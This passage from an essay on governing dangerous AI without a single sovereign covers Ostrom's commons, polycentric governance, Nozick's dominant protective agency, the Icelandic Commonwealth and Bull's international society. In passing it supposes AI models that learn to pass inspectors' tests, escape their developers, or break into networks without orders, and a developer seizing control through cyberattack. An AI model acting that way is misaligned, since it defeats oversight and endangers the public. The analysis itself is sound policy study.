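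A later experiment, reported in *Swords without covenants do not lead to self-governance*, found that punishment by fellow players did not raise yields, whether or not players could talk, and was unnecessary when they could. Communication mattered more than punishment both in this experiment and in the earlier ones by Ostrom and colleagues. But no single player could destroy the shared pool in either. Players in the earlier experiments earned between $15 and $25, a small temptation compared with a lead in the AI race.

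Who imposes the rule also seems to matter. Juan-Camilo Cárdenas and two colleagues ran a similar game with villagers in Colombia. In five villages the players could talk, and in five others the researchers imposed a limit with a 1 in 16 chance of inspection each round. Villagers under the outside rule took more from the shared forest than those who could talk. The result counts against weak outside enforcement, but a sovereign that inspected everyone might have done better.

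### Many centres of decision

Ostrom's eighth principle, that users organise in layers, is related to the wider idea of polycentric governance. Her husband, Vincent Ostrom, introduced it with Charles Tiebout and Robert Warren in a 1961 article on American cities. Reformers complained that a typical metropolitan area was chaotic because dozens of towns, counties and special districts governed it. The article defined a polycentric arrangement as one with "many centers of decision making that are formally independent of each other". It added that these centres work as a system only so far as they take one another into account, whether by competing, by making contracts and cooperating, or by turning to "central mechanisms to resolve conflicts".

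Polycentric governance is different from anarchy, which is the absence of a common government. In polycentric governance, many decision-making centres adjust to one another, with or without a common government above them. The suburbs of Los Angeles have polycentric governance under the government of California. Two hostile states that share no rules live in anarchy without polycentric governance, while states that coordinate through treaties and joint bodies have both.

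Polycentric governance also differs from federalism. A federation divides power between a central government and regions, usually under one constitution. A polycentric system may contain a federation, but it may also include companies, professional bodies and single-purpose agencies whose territories overlap. A system is fragmented rather than polycentric when its many centres ignore one another, as when one town empties its sewage upstream of the next town's water intake.

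Elinor Ostrom's first research was on a polycentric system near Los Angeles. Cities, water companies and oil firms were pumping so much groundwater that seawater was entering the basin. They met in a private association, fought in court, negotiated limits on pumping, and persuaded the legislature and voters to create a special district that would refill the basin. When her student William Blomquist went back years later, the arrangements were still working and the basins were in much better condition.

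In Hobbes's regress argument, whoever judges the limits of power must be the real sovereign. The groundwater case suggests, in partial reply, that different bodies can have the last word on different questions. A court ruled on pumping rights, and voters decided on the new district. Hobbes could answer that all of them stood under the state of California and the United States, which would have stopped a company from seizing the wells by force. The case therefore shows that one body need not decide everything, but it does not show that order can survive when the centres refuse to accept any judgement against them.

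### Climate change and the failures of many centres

In papers from 2009 and 2010, Elinor Ostrom extended the idea to climate change, where no state stands above the others. She argued against waiting for a single global treaty. Cities, companies and countries could begin cutting emissions at once, partly because doing so also brings local benefits such as cleaner air and lower fuel bills. Their efforts would build trust and show others what works. She acknowledged that some would free-ride, that polluting industries might move to places with weaker rules, and that firms might game the schemes that reward cuts.

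Some AI rules bring similar local benefits. A country that makes developers secure their models against theft protects its own banks and hospitals as well as the rest of the world. But a country that forbade its firms to train the most capable models would bear most of the burden itself and share the benefit with everyone, while a rival could attract its customers and engineers. Every cut in emissions helps a little, whereas a ban on some dangerous form of AI might achieve almost nothing if one capable country refused to join.

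Scholars who admire polycentric governance have also studied how it breaks down. In 2020 Michael McGinnis, a colleague of the Ostroms at Indiana University, worked with Elizabeth Baldwin and Andreas Thiel to examine when such systems can sustain themselves and what causes them to fail, from inside as well as outside. Rich or well-connected groups can deal with many overlapping bodies more easily than others can, so the arrangement can entrench inequality. Citizens may be unable to tell who is responsible. The bodies may also favour small changes when the problem calls for a large one, or fail to coordinate at all. These weaknesses bear directly on AI, because a large AI company can send lawyers to every regulator and standards meeting, while a small group worried about safety cannot.

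### Whether dangerous AI is a commons

A common-pool resource is hard to exclude people from, and one person's use leaves less for others. The main ingredients of AI do not combine these traits neatly. Computer chips are closer to private goods, because only one firm can use a chip at a time and suppliers can refuse to sell to a buyer. A model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, are the opposite once published, because anyone can copy them without using them up. Safety from an AI catastrophe is a public good, because nobody can be excluded from it and one person's safety does not reduce anyone else's.

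Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence*, nevertheless argues that people can treat AI as a commons. He points out that even a freely copied dataset takes labour and money to curate, host and maintain. On this basis he applies Ostrom's eight principles to data, computing power, models, evaluation tools and energy. The argument is reasonable for institutions such as data cooperatives, whose members want to share a useful resource and keep it in good order. Preventing catastrophe is a different task, because the aim may be to keep the most dangerous models from almost everyone, whereas a well-run commons gives its members lasting access.

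If the world can tolerate only so much risk from AI, that margin resembles a shared pasture, because each reckless developer uses up part of it and is hard to stop. Ostrom lists reliable indicators and a shared understanding of the resource among the conditions that help users organise. Herders can see bare ground, but AI developers disagree about how much danger there is. Ostrom adds that users tend to organise only after they notice real scarcity, and may not adapt in time if conditions change fast. Delay may do more lasting harm with AI than with a fishery, because a depleted fish stock can often recover but nobody can recall published model weights.

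She also compares her baseline game, in which players could not talk, to large unorganised groups drawing on an international commons. The AI race looks better on that point because the few firms and governments leading it can talk to one another, as the signatories of the September 2026 White House commitment did.

The seventh principle complicates the use of these cases against Hobbes, because the users organized themselves under a state. The irrigators of eastern Spain had won their autonomy within a kingdom whose assembly could limit the king. The Alanya fishers deposited their list of sites with the mayor and police, and their cooperative relied on a national law that gave it authority over local arrangements. Ostrom herself says that in modern economies users rarely govern a resource entirely without rules from outside authorities. Officials did not enforce the irrigators' turns from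 day to day, but a state was there to deter armed strangers and sometimes to uphold agreements.

Many commons are therefore evidence that a sovereign can leave a great deal to others, but weaker evidence that people can do without one. That evidence is useful for AI companies inside a country, where a government could recognise their joint rules and step in when the rules fail. Between countries, there is no higher authority to interfere with the users' right to organise or to back it up.

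### The weakest link

The economist Scott Barrett, in *Why Cooperate?* (2007), sorts global problems by how each country's conduct affects the result. Climate change is a problem of total effort, because it depends on the sum of everyone's emissions. The non-use of nuclear weapons depends on mutual restraint, since each country has to refrain from a particular act. Eradicating a disease is a weakest-link problem, in which everyone's safety depends on the least careful participant. As long as smallpox was spreading in one country, it could return to all the others.

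AI racing is mainly a problem of mutual restraint among a few powerful actors. Misuse is a weakest-link problem if one leaked or carelessly released model is enough for a mass killing, and loss of control is one too if a single system that escapes its developer could threaten everyone. AI safety research is closer to a total-effort problem, though one very good result might help all developers at once.

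Suppose 100 developers each keep a vital safety rule with a probability of 99.9 per cent in any year. A fishery whose users were that honest would be in excellent health. But if a single breach causes a catastrophe, and breaches are independent, the chance of a catastrophe is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 9.5 per cent a year. Castellón's system worked despite about 200 recorded thefts a year, but it would have failed if a single theft had been catastrophic. Even in the most successful laboratory groups, if 4 per cent of individual choices broke the agreement and players acted independently, at least one of the eight players would have broken it in about 28 per cent of rounds.

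Barrett's category also offers some encouragement, because in many weakest-link problems the laggard lacks money or skill and has no wish to cheat. Once every other country had eliminated smallpox, each remaining country had good reason to eliminate it too, and donors had good reason to help pay. The campaign succeeded without a world government in command, and the last natural case occurred in Somalia in 1977. Few governments want a terrorist to build a pathogen on their territory, so richer countries could likewise pay for secure laboratories and data centres in poorer ones.

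Smallpox vaccinators, however, were looking for a visible disease and could stop once it was gone. AI inspectors would have to keep watching indefinitely for people who were trying to hide. Even the smallpox campaign had a weak link, because the Soviet Union supported eradication while secretly growing the virus for use as a weapon.

### Redundancy, experiment and resistance to capture

Defenders of polycentric governance reply that several centres can back one another up. Ostrom saw this in Spain, where farmers watched both the guards and each other, so the system still worked if one guard fell asleep. Suppose three inspectors each miss a dangerous AI project one time in ten. If their mistakes are independent, all three will miss the same project only one time in a thousand, which may be better than one powerful agency could manage.

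This holds only if the project has to get past all three inspectors. If they work in different countries and the developer can choose where to build, it will choose the country with the most careless inspector, and adding a fourth country can only make things worse. Overlapping authority makes people safer when a dangerous project needs several permissions, for example from a chip supplier, a data centre and a national regulator, but less safe when one permission is enough. Independence is also hard to achieve, because inspectors who rely on the same test will all miss a dangerous model that has learned to pass it.

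The second advantage of polycentric governance is that it allows experiments. Ostrom regards every policy as an experiment that may fail, so it is better for many groups to try different rules than for one authority to impose the same mistake on everyone. This is a strong argument for trying different ways to audit companies, test models or protect whistleblowers. It is a much weaker argument for letting countries differ on whether to release a model that could help someone make a pathogen, because other countries might not survive one country's mistake and so could not learn from it.

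Ostrom thought that some commons need more than parallel local experiments. She believed larger bodies are better at settling conflicts, gathering scientific knowledge, checking on local groups and regulating global resources. She wanted them to overlap with local groups, without any one centre directing the whole. For AI, this would allow a single worldwide rule against the most dangerous acts, with many bodies enforcing it and many other matters left to local choice.

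The third argument concerns capture, in which the people a regulator is supposed to control gain control of it. In some of the nationalised forests, governments paid foresters so little that many lived partly on bribes. Someone who wanted to corrupt a single world authority over AI would need to succeed only once, and could then use its powers against everyone else. If one of several independent centres were captured, the others could object and keep their own rules in force. This advantage remains when inspectors miss some breaches, so it counts in favour of several centres even where weakest-link dangers count against them. It may be lost, though, if one company can influence all the centres at once.

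Developers and governments building such a system would need sanctions as well as overlapping inspections. Garrido-Merchán finds that groups of health institutions that train a shared model without pooling their patients' data are strong on boundaries, monitoring and collective choice but weak on graduated sanctions. One reason may be that members join voluntarily and can leave if a penalty annoys them, whereas an irrigator who left would lose his farm's water.

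Penalties for dangerous AI also need to start before serious harm occurs. Valencia's farmers could forgive a first theft because it did little harm, but nobody could treat a first catastrophe so lightly. Light penalties would have to apply to earlier, less harmful acts, such as a late safety report or a refused inspection. Repeated refusals could bring heavier penalties, ending with the loss of access to chips before the developer had built anything it could not control.

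## How one protective agency could come to dominate

The ranchers and irrigators of the last two sections kept order among themselves with a government in the background. Some critics of anarchy think this is not a coincidence. They accept that people without a ruler might keep order for a time, but argue that their arrangements for doing so would gradually turn into a ruler. If these critics are right, a world with many centres of power will eventually become a world with one.

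### Nozick's derivation of the state

The American philosopher Robert Nozick gave the best-known version of this argument in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He starts from John Locke's state of nature rather than Hobbes's war. Locke, an English philosopher of the generation after Hobbes, described a condition in which most people respect one another's lives and property most of the time. Nozick considers this the best anarchy anyone could reasonably hope for. If a state would grow even out of that, without violating anyone's rights along the way, anarchists have no principled objection to it.

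Even decent people quarrel, and each judges his own case, overestimates his injury and takes too much in return. The other side then retaliates, and neither can be sure that the feud is over. A victim weaker than the offender gets nothing. Neighbours therefore form mutual-protection associations, but every member is then always on call, and a paranoid or quarrelsome member can drag the rest into fights. So associations start to investigate complaints before acting on them, and to pay specialists to do the work. Eventually, several agencies sell protection policies in the same area.

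Sooner or later a client of one agency accuses a client of another, and the agencies disagree about who is right. Nozick thinks only three outcomes are worth considering:

1. The agencies fight and the same one always wins. The loser's clients are badly protected, so they move to the winner.
2. Each agency wins near its own headquarters. Clients who live in the wrong area move house or change agency, and a border forms.
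3. The agencies fight evenly, or foresee that they would. To avoid the expense, they agree to obey a judge in cases where they differ, and so become parts of one legal system.

In each case, almost everyone in a territory ends up under a single system of enforcement. This happens because the value of protection depends on how strong other people's protectors are. Each client who moves to the strongest agency makes the weaker agencies' policies less valuable, which gives the next client a reason to move. Most markets do not develop this way, since a cheap car, for example, still runs when the neighbours buy better ones.

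Nozick says this dominant agency still differs from a state in two ways. It protects only those who pay, and it has not stopped "independents", people who belong to no agency, from punishing those who wrong them. Suppose an independent decides on flimsy evidence that a client of the agency robbed him. Nozick holds that everyone has a right to resist punishment by an unreliable or unfair procedure, and the agency exercises this right for its clients. The agency grants that independents have the same right, but it trusts its own procedures and can punish anyone who resists them, so in practice only its judgement counts. Nozick calls this a de facto monopoly. He calls the resulting arrangement an "ultraminimal state", which controls the use of force but protects only its customers.

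In the last step, the agency compensates the independents. Its ban leaves them unable to threaten anyone who harms them, although some would have punished only the guilty. Nozick thinks people who forbid a risky activity for their own safety must make up for the disadvantage they impose. If they forbid an epileptic to drive, they owe him the cost of taxis, less what he would have spent on a car. The cheapest way to compensate independents is usually to protect them against the agency's own clients, at a reduced price if they are poor. Once the agency provides this protection, Nozick counts it as a minimal state.

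Nozick calls this an invisible-hand explanation, after Adam Smith. Such an explanation shows how something that looks designed could arise from people who were aiming at something else. Money is one of his examples. People in a barter economy accept goods that they expect to trade on easily, which makes those goods even easier to trade, until one of them serves as money without anyone having planned it. In the same way, clients want safety, agencies want business, and "no one need have intended to produce a state", as he later put it in *Invisible-Hand Explanations*. The explanation covers the growth of the monopoly better than it covers compensation, because Nozick admits that the owners of an ultraminimal state might refuse to compensate anyone, and he relies on them to do what they ought to do.

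He also asks whether people who preferred anarchy could stop the process. Suppose two people each decide whether to join an association and try to keep the other from joining one. If only one does, he gets 10 and the other gets 0. If both do, each gets 5, and if neither does, each gets 7. Each does better by joining whatever the other does, so both join and get 5, although they would have got 7 if neither had joined. The state is then the bad outcome of a prisoner's dilemma, although other writers present it as the solution to one. Anyone who tried to force people to stay unorganised would need allies, and so would have to found the kind of association he opposed.

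### Whether a monopoly would arise

In *Robert Nozick and the Immaculate Conception of the State*, the economist Murray Rothbard, who wanted to abolish the state, attacks almost every step of Nozick's argument. He argues that agencies would rarely fight, because fighting is expensive and drives clients away. They would agree on arbitrators beforehand. Rothbard thinks Nozick is wrong to treat all these agreements as "one unified federal judicial system", because two parties need only one outsider to settle their dispute, so thousands of arbitrators could work without a common head. The United States had more than 23,000 professional arbitrators when Rothbard wrote. He also draws on Roy Childs's essay *The Invisible Hand Strikes Back* (1977), which argues that one might as well call all food growers together a monopoly.

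This is a good objection to Nozick's third outcome, but the evidence for it is weaker. Arbitrators and private guards in the United States compete under a government that stops them from fighting, so their peaceful competition tells us little about agencies with no government above them. Rothbard also cites the medieval fairs of Champagne, where several courts competed for merchants' business, but those fairs depended on the counts of Champagne, whose officials policed them.

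Rothbard and Childs also deny that a dominant agency could rightfully suppress its rivals. Independents could call the agency risky as justifiably as it calls them risky, and Childs asks who would check a monopoly that judges its own conduct. He points out that a decision to outlaw competitors is conscious and highly visible, so it hardly fits an invisible-hand explanation. Rothbard further objects that the agency would have no right to interfere in disputes among independents, which Nozick had already accepted.

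Rothbard holds that nobody may use force except against an overt act of aggression. He thinks that once fear of risk can justify force, there is no stopping point short of total control. The warning is reasonable, but his rule would make it wrong to stop someone from building a weapon that could kill millions until he began to use it. People who worry about dangerous AI but still want order without a sovereign cannot adopt this rule.

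### Bargaining over law

David Friedman, another economist who favours private law enforcement, explains in *Anarchy and Efficient Law* (1996) how agencies might avoid both war and merger. Each pair of agencies that expects disputes signs a contract naming a private court and the rules it will apply. Different pairs may choose different courts. An agency serving a religious sect that forbids oaths could negotiate trials without them. If a change in the rules would help one agency's clients more than it hurt the other's, the agencies could agree to it and compensate the losers. Twenty agencies would form 190 pairs, though the expense of dealing with many legal codes would push them towards similar arrangements.

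Friedman concedes that the first bargain between agencies rests on threats, since agencies that cannot agree on a court must settle disputes by force. He expects such bargains to last, noting that national borders do not move half a mile whenever one country becomes slightly richer. He also concedes that two agencies will ignore their contract's effects on everyone else, so contracts between AI developers could work badly for outsiders, as a close-knit group's norms can.

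### Cowen's dilemma

The economist Tyler Cowen raised a different difficulty in *Law as a Public Good* (1992). He does not need the agencies to fight. His argument starts from their success in cooperating, and in his *Rejoinder to David Friedman on the Economics of Anarchy* it runs roughly as follows:

1. Clients will not hire an agency whose decisions other agencies ignore, so each agency must cooperate with its competitors.
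2. This cooperation is stable only if the agencies can together punish one that defies the arbitrators, for example by promising its clients that it will never hand them over for trial.
3. Whatever punishes such an outlaw, whether a boycott or violence, can also punish an agency that undercuts an agreed price, or a newcomer.
4. Agencies would profit from fixing prices and keeping newcomers out.

Order breaks down unless the agencies can punish outlaws, but agencies that can do so can also form a cartel. A cartel holding most of the armed force in a society could collect taxes and would in effect be a state. Ordinary cartels tend to collapse because a member cheats or a new firm enters the market. Here neither could attract clients, because no other agency would deal with them. Cowen adds that having many agencies would not help much. The United States has many police forces, but few independent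 authorities with the final say.

Bryan Caplan's reply, *Outline of a Critique of Tyler Cowen's "Law as a Public Good"* (1993), disputes the claim that the same punishment works against both outlaws and price-cutters. A firm that refuses to deal with a thief serves its own interest, but one that refuses to deal with a price-cutter gives up a profitable trade to benefit the whole industry, so each cartel member is tempted to leave the boycott to the others. A boycott could therefore hold against outlaws and fail against price-cutters. Caplan also points out that an industry may have several networks, as credit cards do with Visa and Mastercard. He thinks protection agencies would form a weak network, because most crime is local and agencies could earn money from patrols and guard duty even if the others shut them out. *Networks, law, and the paradox of cooperation* (2003), by Caplan and Edward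 Stringham, defends the same distinction between self-enforcing cooperation and other cooperation, using evidence on how networks behaved before and after antitrust law.

Caplan's distinction weakens the third premise but does not remove it, because he accepts that a strong network can enforce even a costly boycott by expelling members who ignore it. Much therefore depends on how badly members need the network, which is an empirical question for each industry. Caplan also does not discuss the problem that a firm has a selfish reason to avoid a partner who might rob it, but not one who endangers only strangers. A developer careless about pathogens could still be a good business partner. Punishing it would take a boycott that costs the boycotters money, and developers able to organise one could probably organise a cartel too.

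### The Icelandic Commonwealth

Medieval Iceland comes closer than any modern market to the society these writers imagined. From 930 to 1262 it had laws and courts but no king, army or police. Chieftaincies were private property that owners could sell, share or leave to their heirs, and their number was fixed, at 36 at first and somewhat more later. Each free farmer chose a chieftain to support him in disputes and could switch once a year. The chieftains met every summer at a national assembly, the Althing, where an elected lawspeaker recited the law and courts heard cases.

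A court could award compensation or declare a man an outlaw, whom anyone could kill without owing his family anything. The winner then had to collect the payment or pursue the outlaw himself, with help from his kin and chieftain. A chieftain who would not help his followers could lose them. Someone too weak to enforce a judgment could transfer his claim to a stronger man, who would pursue it for part or all of the award, so even a poor man's claim was worth something.

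Iceland's chieftaincy system lasted more than three centuries. But by the early thirteenth century about half a dozen families had acquired most of the chieftaincies. They had also grown rich, partly from a church tithe introduced in the 1090s, much of which went to the landowners who controlled church property. With few independent chieftains left, a farmer could no longer threaten to switch to another chieftain. From about 1220 the families fought for control of the country, and King Hákon of Norway won over several of their leaders. Between 1262 and 1264 the Icelanders swore allegiance to him and agreed to pay him tax, partly in the hope of peace.

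In a 1979 article on Iceland, Friedman estimated that the fighting killed about 350 people over some fifty years in a population of around 70,000. That is roughly one person in 10,000 a year, close to the American murder rate when he wrote. His estimate suggests that the collapse was less bloody than its reputation implies. But it counts only deaths, and Icelanders at the time found the violence bad enough to accept a foreign king.

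Defenders of the Commonwealth blame the tithe and the Norwegian crown. Critics say that chieftaincies that could be bought and sold were always likely to end up in a few hands. Protection in Iceland did concentrate, as Nozick expected, but slowly, and no family ever became the dominant agency. The case fits Cowen somewhat better, because the law limited the number of chieftaincies, so an ambitious farmer had to buy into an existing one and could not set up a rival. Iceland also shows that a neighboring sovereign may take over when local order fails, a danger that Nozick's story leaves out.

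### Wendt's world state

Alexander Wendt's 2003 article "Why a World State Is Inevitable" extends this reasoning to the whole planet. Wendt argues that people and states want others to recognise them as equals, and that those denied recognition eventually fight for it. As weapons become more destructive, denying recognition becomes more dangerous. He therefore expects states to move from mere coexistence to shared rules, then to a community that renounces war among its members, then to joint defence against aggressors, and finally to a common monopoly on legitimate force. Countries could keep their own cultures and governments in this world state. Unlike Nozick's dominant agency, it would depend on its members regarding one another as equals, so conquest alone would not produce a stable one.

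Vaughn Shannon objected in 2005 that Wendt's account leaves too little room for choice. Wendt had become known for arguing that "anarchy is what states make of it", and if that is so, leaders can choose something other than a world state, such as permanent joint defence. Even if Wendt is right that states are moving toward a world state, his process needs time for hostile peoples to change their view of one another, and dangerous AI might not allow that time.

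### Dominance by one developer

A developer could come to dominate AI without setting out to rule anyone. If criminals use AI to find flaws in software, a bank wants defensive AI at least as good as theirs to protect its network, and will tend to buy the best. Its payments help the leading developer buy more chips and train a better model, which attracts the next bank. This is Nozick's spiral, which arises because the value of protection depends on how strong other people's is. But banks can buy from several developers at once, governments are reluctant to depend on a foreign one, and a bank that has fixed its software has less to fear from capable attackers.

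Network effects might reinforce the advantage. The LessWrong post *On the Baker-Anthropic Conversation, Power Acquisition and Escape Velocity* discusses a public argument between the investor Gavin Baker and members of Anthropic over whether one company could pull permanently ahead. One commenter observes that copies of the same AI can probably work together better than different people can, or than AI systems from rival companies. Organisations have historically lost efficiency as they grew, because their members misunderstand one another and pursue their own careers. If copies of one AI avoid these problems, a major limit on size disappears. This advantage in teamwork looks doubtful for now, since Srinivasan and colleagues found that teams of identical agents were often less careful than a single agent.

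Self-improvement, in which AI does the research that produces better AI, is the most dramatic possibility. Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, argues in *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* (2026) that self-improvement would make one developer dominant only if capability doubled in much less time than the leader's head start. Suppose rivals follow the same path three months behind. If capability doubles every six months, the leader stays about 1.4 times as capable. If it doubles every two weeks, the leader is about 90 times as capable.

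Millidge leans towards the slower case. Training a successor model took three to six months when Millidge wrote in January 2026, and new chips and power supplies take months or years to arrive. Returns also seem to diminish, since each equal reduction in a model's error requires doubling the resources spent on training. If each round of improvement yields less than the last, rivals catch up. But Millidge calls all this weak evidence and allows that an AI system might improve itself by learning as it works, without a new training run.

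A modest lead could still grow over the years, because a larger developer earns more and can invest more. Millidge replies that rivals would see this coming. In strategy games with several human players, the others usually unite against the leader, who can defeat any one of them but not all of them together. Countries have done the same, as the next section describes. Whether developers would unite in time depends on how fast the leader pulls ahead. Suppose the leader has 30 per cent of the world's AI capability and everyone else has 70. If its strength relative to theirs doubles every three years, they have about three years and eight months before it outweighs them combined, a threshold the LessWrong post calls "escape velocity". If it doubles every three months, they have less than four months to notice the danger, overcome their quarrels and act. The post cites a price war started by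 Meta and several large companies' joint support for models that anyone can download as early signs of a counter-coalition.

The case for unplanned dominance depends mostly on rapid self-improvement. Without it, several powerful developers seem more likely than a single dominant one, but keeping them balanced creates its own problems. Millidge points out that even a developer with no hope of winning benefits from racing, because a smaller gap gives the leader less time to turn its advantage into permanent control. This racing leaves everyone less time for safety. A coalition able to contain the leader could also shut out every newcomer, as Cowen's cartel would.

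Unlike Nozick's agencies, a developer also operates under a government. That government might take over the company before the company became dominant, which would move the problem from companies to states. Or the government might come to depend on the company so heavily that it could no longer give the company orders.

### A sovereign that nobody chose

If Nozick is right that competition tends to produce a sovereign, he supports the Leviathan argument's prediction more than its recommendation. Nozick's state is legitimate only because every step towards it respects people's rights. A developer that won by breaking into its rivals' computers and corrupting their models would not meet that condition, and Millidge names cyberattack as the most obvious and rapid way to turn a lead into control. Even an honest winner that forbade everyone else to build powerful AI would, on Nozick's principle,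 owe them protection from its own customers, but nothing in the process would force it to provide that protection.

The agency that comes to dominate need not be safe. Competition favours whoever attracts customers and wins conflicts, and a developer may get ahead by testing its systems less. Nobody would have planned the agency's dominance, so there would be no limits on its power set beforehand.

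Nozick observes that cautious people often compare the worst anarchy with an ordinary state. He thinks they would choose the anarchy if they compared it with the worst possible state. Advocates of a single power over AI usually imagine a competent and restrained one. If the power is likely to be whoever wins a race, they should compare anarchy with rule by the winner.

Keeping many centres of power would therefore require deliberate effort, for example an agreement to limit how far anyone may pull ahead. Those who prefer a sovereign would do better to design one with limits than to wait for the race to produce one.

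## International society and its institutions

Governments have tried to preserve several centres of power, with long interruptions, for more than three centuries. The English School, a tradition in the study of world politics that developed mainly in Britain from the late 1950s, has studied these efforts most closely. Its best-known member, Hedley Bull, rejected the domestic analogy, so he had to explain where order among states comes from. *The Anarchical Society* argues that states have formed a society of their own, with institutions that do some of the work a government does inside a country.

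### System, society and world order

An international system, in Bull's sense, exists wherever states deal with one another so regularly that each must take the others' likely conduct into account. In an international society, the states also recognise common interests, consider themselves bound by common rules and cooperate in running common institutions. *Class on Hedley Bull*, teaching notes by the philosopher Joshua Cohen, uses the Mongols and the peoples they invaded as an example of contact without an international society. The Mongols believed they had a mandate from Heaven to rule, but their enemies did not share this belief.

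World order is order among mankind as a whole, not only among states. Bull valued order among states mainly because it contributes to world order, but order among states can exist without world order. For example, two governments could keep all their promises to each other while a pathogen designed with AI killed millions of their citizens.

English School writers also disagree about how much states can agree on. Pluralists think they agree on little beyond the terms of coexistence, such as respecting borders, keeping treaties and staying out of one another's internal affairs. Solidarists think states share enough values to enforce them together, against an aggressor or, in later versions, against a government that massacres its own people. In a 1966 essay Bull leaned towards pluralism. He feared that if states claimed to enforce a common law while disagreeing about what it required, each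 side in a war would claim to be enforcing the law, and the limits both sides accepted would weaken.

A telephone line for reporting AI accidents needs only pluralist agreement. A worldwide ban on some kind of AI, with joint action against any state that broke it, comes close to solidarism. Supporters of the ban could present it as a rule of coexistence, since a catastrophe would cross borders, but governments would still have to agree on when a state had broken it and who should respond.

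Bull uses "institutions" to mean settled practices more than organisations, so his five include war and the balance of power. He died in 1985, so applying them to AI requires extrapolation. The subject closest to AI in recent English School work is cyberspace. Humphreys (2017), in *Bull's Political Vision*, reports Madeline Carr's conclusion that the system of states remains the key mechanism for governing cyberspace, despite the privileged role of private organisations based in the United States.

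### The balance of power

Bull took his definition of the balance of power from the eighteenth-century jurist Emer de Vattel, who said a balance exists when no state is strong enough to lay down the law to the others. A government that expects its neighbours to combine against it has less reason to try for dominance, and if it tries anyway, they may be able to stop it. Bull thought the other institutions depended on this one, because a dominant state could ignore the law and dictate to ambassadors.

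The wars against revolutionary France and Napoleon show how slowly a balance can work. European powers formed seven coalitions between 1792 and 1815. Prussia left the first in 1795 and stayed out of the fighting for eleven years. Austria lost repeatedly, and in 1812 both countries supplied troops for Napoleon's invasion of Russia. Russia, Prussia, Austria and Britain did not all fight him together until after that invasion failed. In March 1814 they promised not to make peace separately and to remain allies for twenty years. They then left France intact as a great power, since destroying it would have upset the balance again.

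A coalition of a few governments could slow even a country with a very strong lead in AI, because the most advanced chips depend on factories and machines in Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands. But while Napoleon's enemies could lose repeatedly and try again, a country with a decisive advantage in AI might not give its rivals a second attempt. The rivals would also have trouble knowing when to act, since they could only guess at the abilities of an unreleased model.

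Balancing can also intensify the race it is supposed to prevent, because a state that cannot slow the leader will try to catch up. Not every government wants a balance. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said in November 2026 that American laboratories needed to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The Chinese government could easily interpret this as a claim to permanent superiority.

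### International law

During the American Civil War, a shipyard near Liverpool built the *Alabama* for the Confederacy. American diplomats warned the British government, which moved to seize the ship too late. The *Alabama* captured or destroyed about 65 merchant vessels from the North. Some American politicians wanted Canada as compensation. Instead, in 1871 the two countries signed a treaty that set out a neutral state's duty to use "due diligence" to prevent such shipbuilding, and submitted the dispute to five arbitrators in Geneva. The arbitrators awarded the United States $15.5 million, and Britain paid.

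The law produced restraint here by turning a grievance that might have grown without limit into a claim that money could settle. Britain was then the world's strongest naval power, and no court could have forced it to pay. But it had a reason to comply. It might later fight a war in which America was neutral, and it did not want American shipyards supplying its enemies.

The case is a closer parallel to AI than most, because the harm came from a private company that its government had failed to control. States could adopt a similar duty of care towards one another, under which a government would be liable for a developer on its territory whose model helped criminals attack another country. A government that might have to pay large damages would have a reason to inspect its developers.

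But the arbitrators ruled ten years after the *Alabama* sailed, on damage that money could repair. No payment could compensate for the loss of a large part of the world's population, and the state responsible might not survive to pay. Other states would have to enforce the duty in response to careless conduct, before it caused a disaster, as with the penalties in a polycentric system. To do that, they would have to learn of the conduct in time.

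### Diplomacy

One night in October 1904, Russian warships crossing the North Sea on their way to fight Japan opened fire on British trawlers, which they had mistaken for Japanese torpedo boats. They killed two fishermen, sank a boat, and hit some of their own ships. British newspapers demanded war, and the Royal Navy prepared to stop the fleet. France, which was friendly with both countries, helped persuade them to hold an international inquiry. Five admirals heard evidence in Paris and found no sign of torpedo boats, and Russia paid compensation.

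Diplomacy prevented a war in this case by establishing that the attack was a blunder. Bull counted reducing friction among diplomacy's functions, along with communicating, negotiating, gathering information, and symbolizing the existence of a society of states. The two governments needed envoys who could meet safely, a friendly third country, and a procedure for inquiries, which states had written into a convention at The Hague five years earlier.

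AI may cause many incidents of this type. If an American company's AI agents broke into a Chinese power company's network without orders, Chinese officials would have to decide quickly whether it was an accident or an attack. A prompt message from Washington might calm them, particularly if American officials had reported earlier accidents honestly. The message would reassure them much less if the company had hidden the break-in from its own government, or if nobody yet knew whose agents were responsible.

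Speed and evidence are further difficulties. The admirals took about two months over their inquiry, and their evidence was sailors' testimony and damaged hulls. Investigators may be unable to reconstruct why an AI system acted as it did, and a government could disguise an attack by blaming its software.

### War

Bull counted war among the institutions of international society. He saw it as both a threat to that society and one of its tools, because states have used it to enforce the law, to preserve the balance of power and sometimes to bring about changes they considered just. The response to Iraq's conquest of Kuwait in August 1990 is a clear case of enforcement. The United Nations Security Council authorised force, and early in 1991 a US-led coalition drove out the Iraqi army, restoring Kuwait's independence, and stopped without taking Baghdad.

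A war to enforce a rule about AI might begin with air strikes on a data centre where a government was training a forbidden model. Big data centres use as much power as a town, so they are hard to hide. But bombs would not destroy copies of the model stored elsewhere, and the engineers could start again. The government might also rush unfinished AI systems into service to defend itself. A strike on a weak state might still gain time, but a strike on China or the United States, the states most able to build dangerous AI, would risk nuclear war.

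Because the prospect of war can restrain governments without any fighting, some writers have proposed an AI version of nuclear deterrence. But the prospect of war also gives a fearful state a reason to strike early, as in the model in *Demonstrating Restraint*. Bull would have recognised this problem, since he regarded war as an institution that states must themselves limit.

### Management by the great powers

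Bull's last institution is the special role of the great powers. In his account, a great power has first-rank military strength, and others accept that it has special rights and duties. Great powers keep order partly by managing their relations with one another, which includes avoiding crises and limiting wars. They also use their strength over other states, sometimes acting together.

In 1830 the Belgians rebelled against the Dutch king, and France and Prussia might have intervened on opposite sides. At a conference in London, Britain, France, Austria, Prussia and Russia decided that Belgium would become an independent and permanently neutral country. The final treaty of 1839 required the Belgians to give up territory they wanted to keep. The settlement prevented a general war in Europe, and Belgium's neutrality lasted until Germany invaded in 1914.

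For AI, the equivalent would be an understanding between the United States and China, because their companies train most of the strongest models. Two parties can bargain more easily than two hundred, and each government could make its own developers comply and could put pressure on smaller countries. But the arrangement would do little for anyone whose interests the two powers overlook, and it would fail whenever they fall out.

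### What Washington and Beijing have agreed on AI

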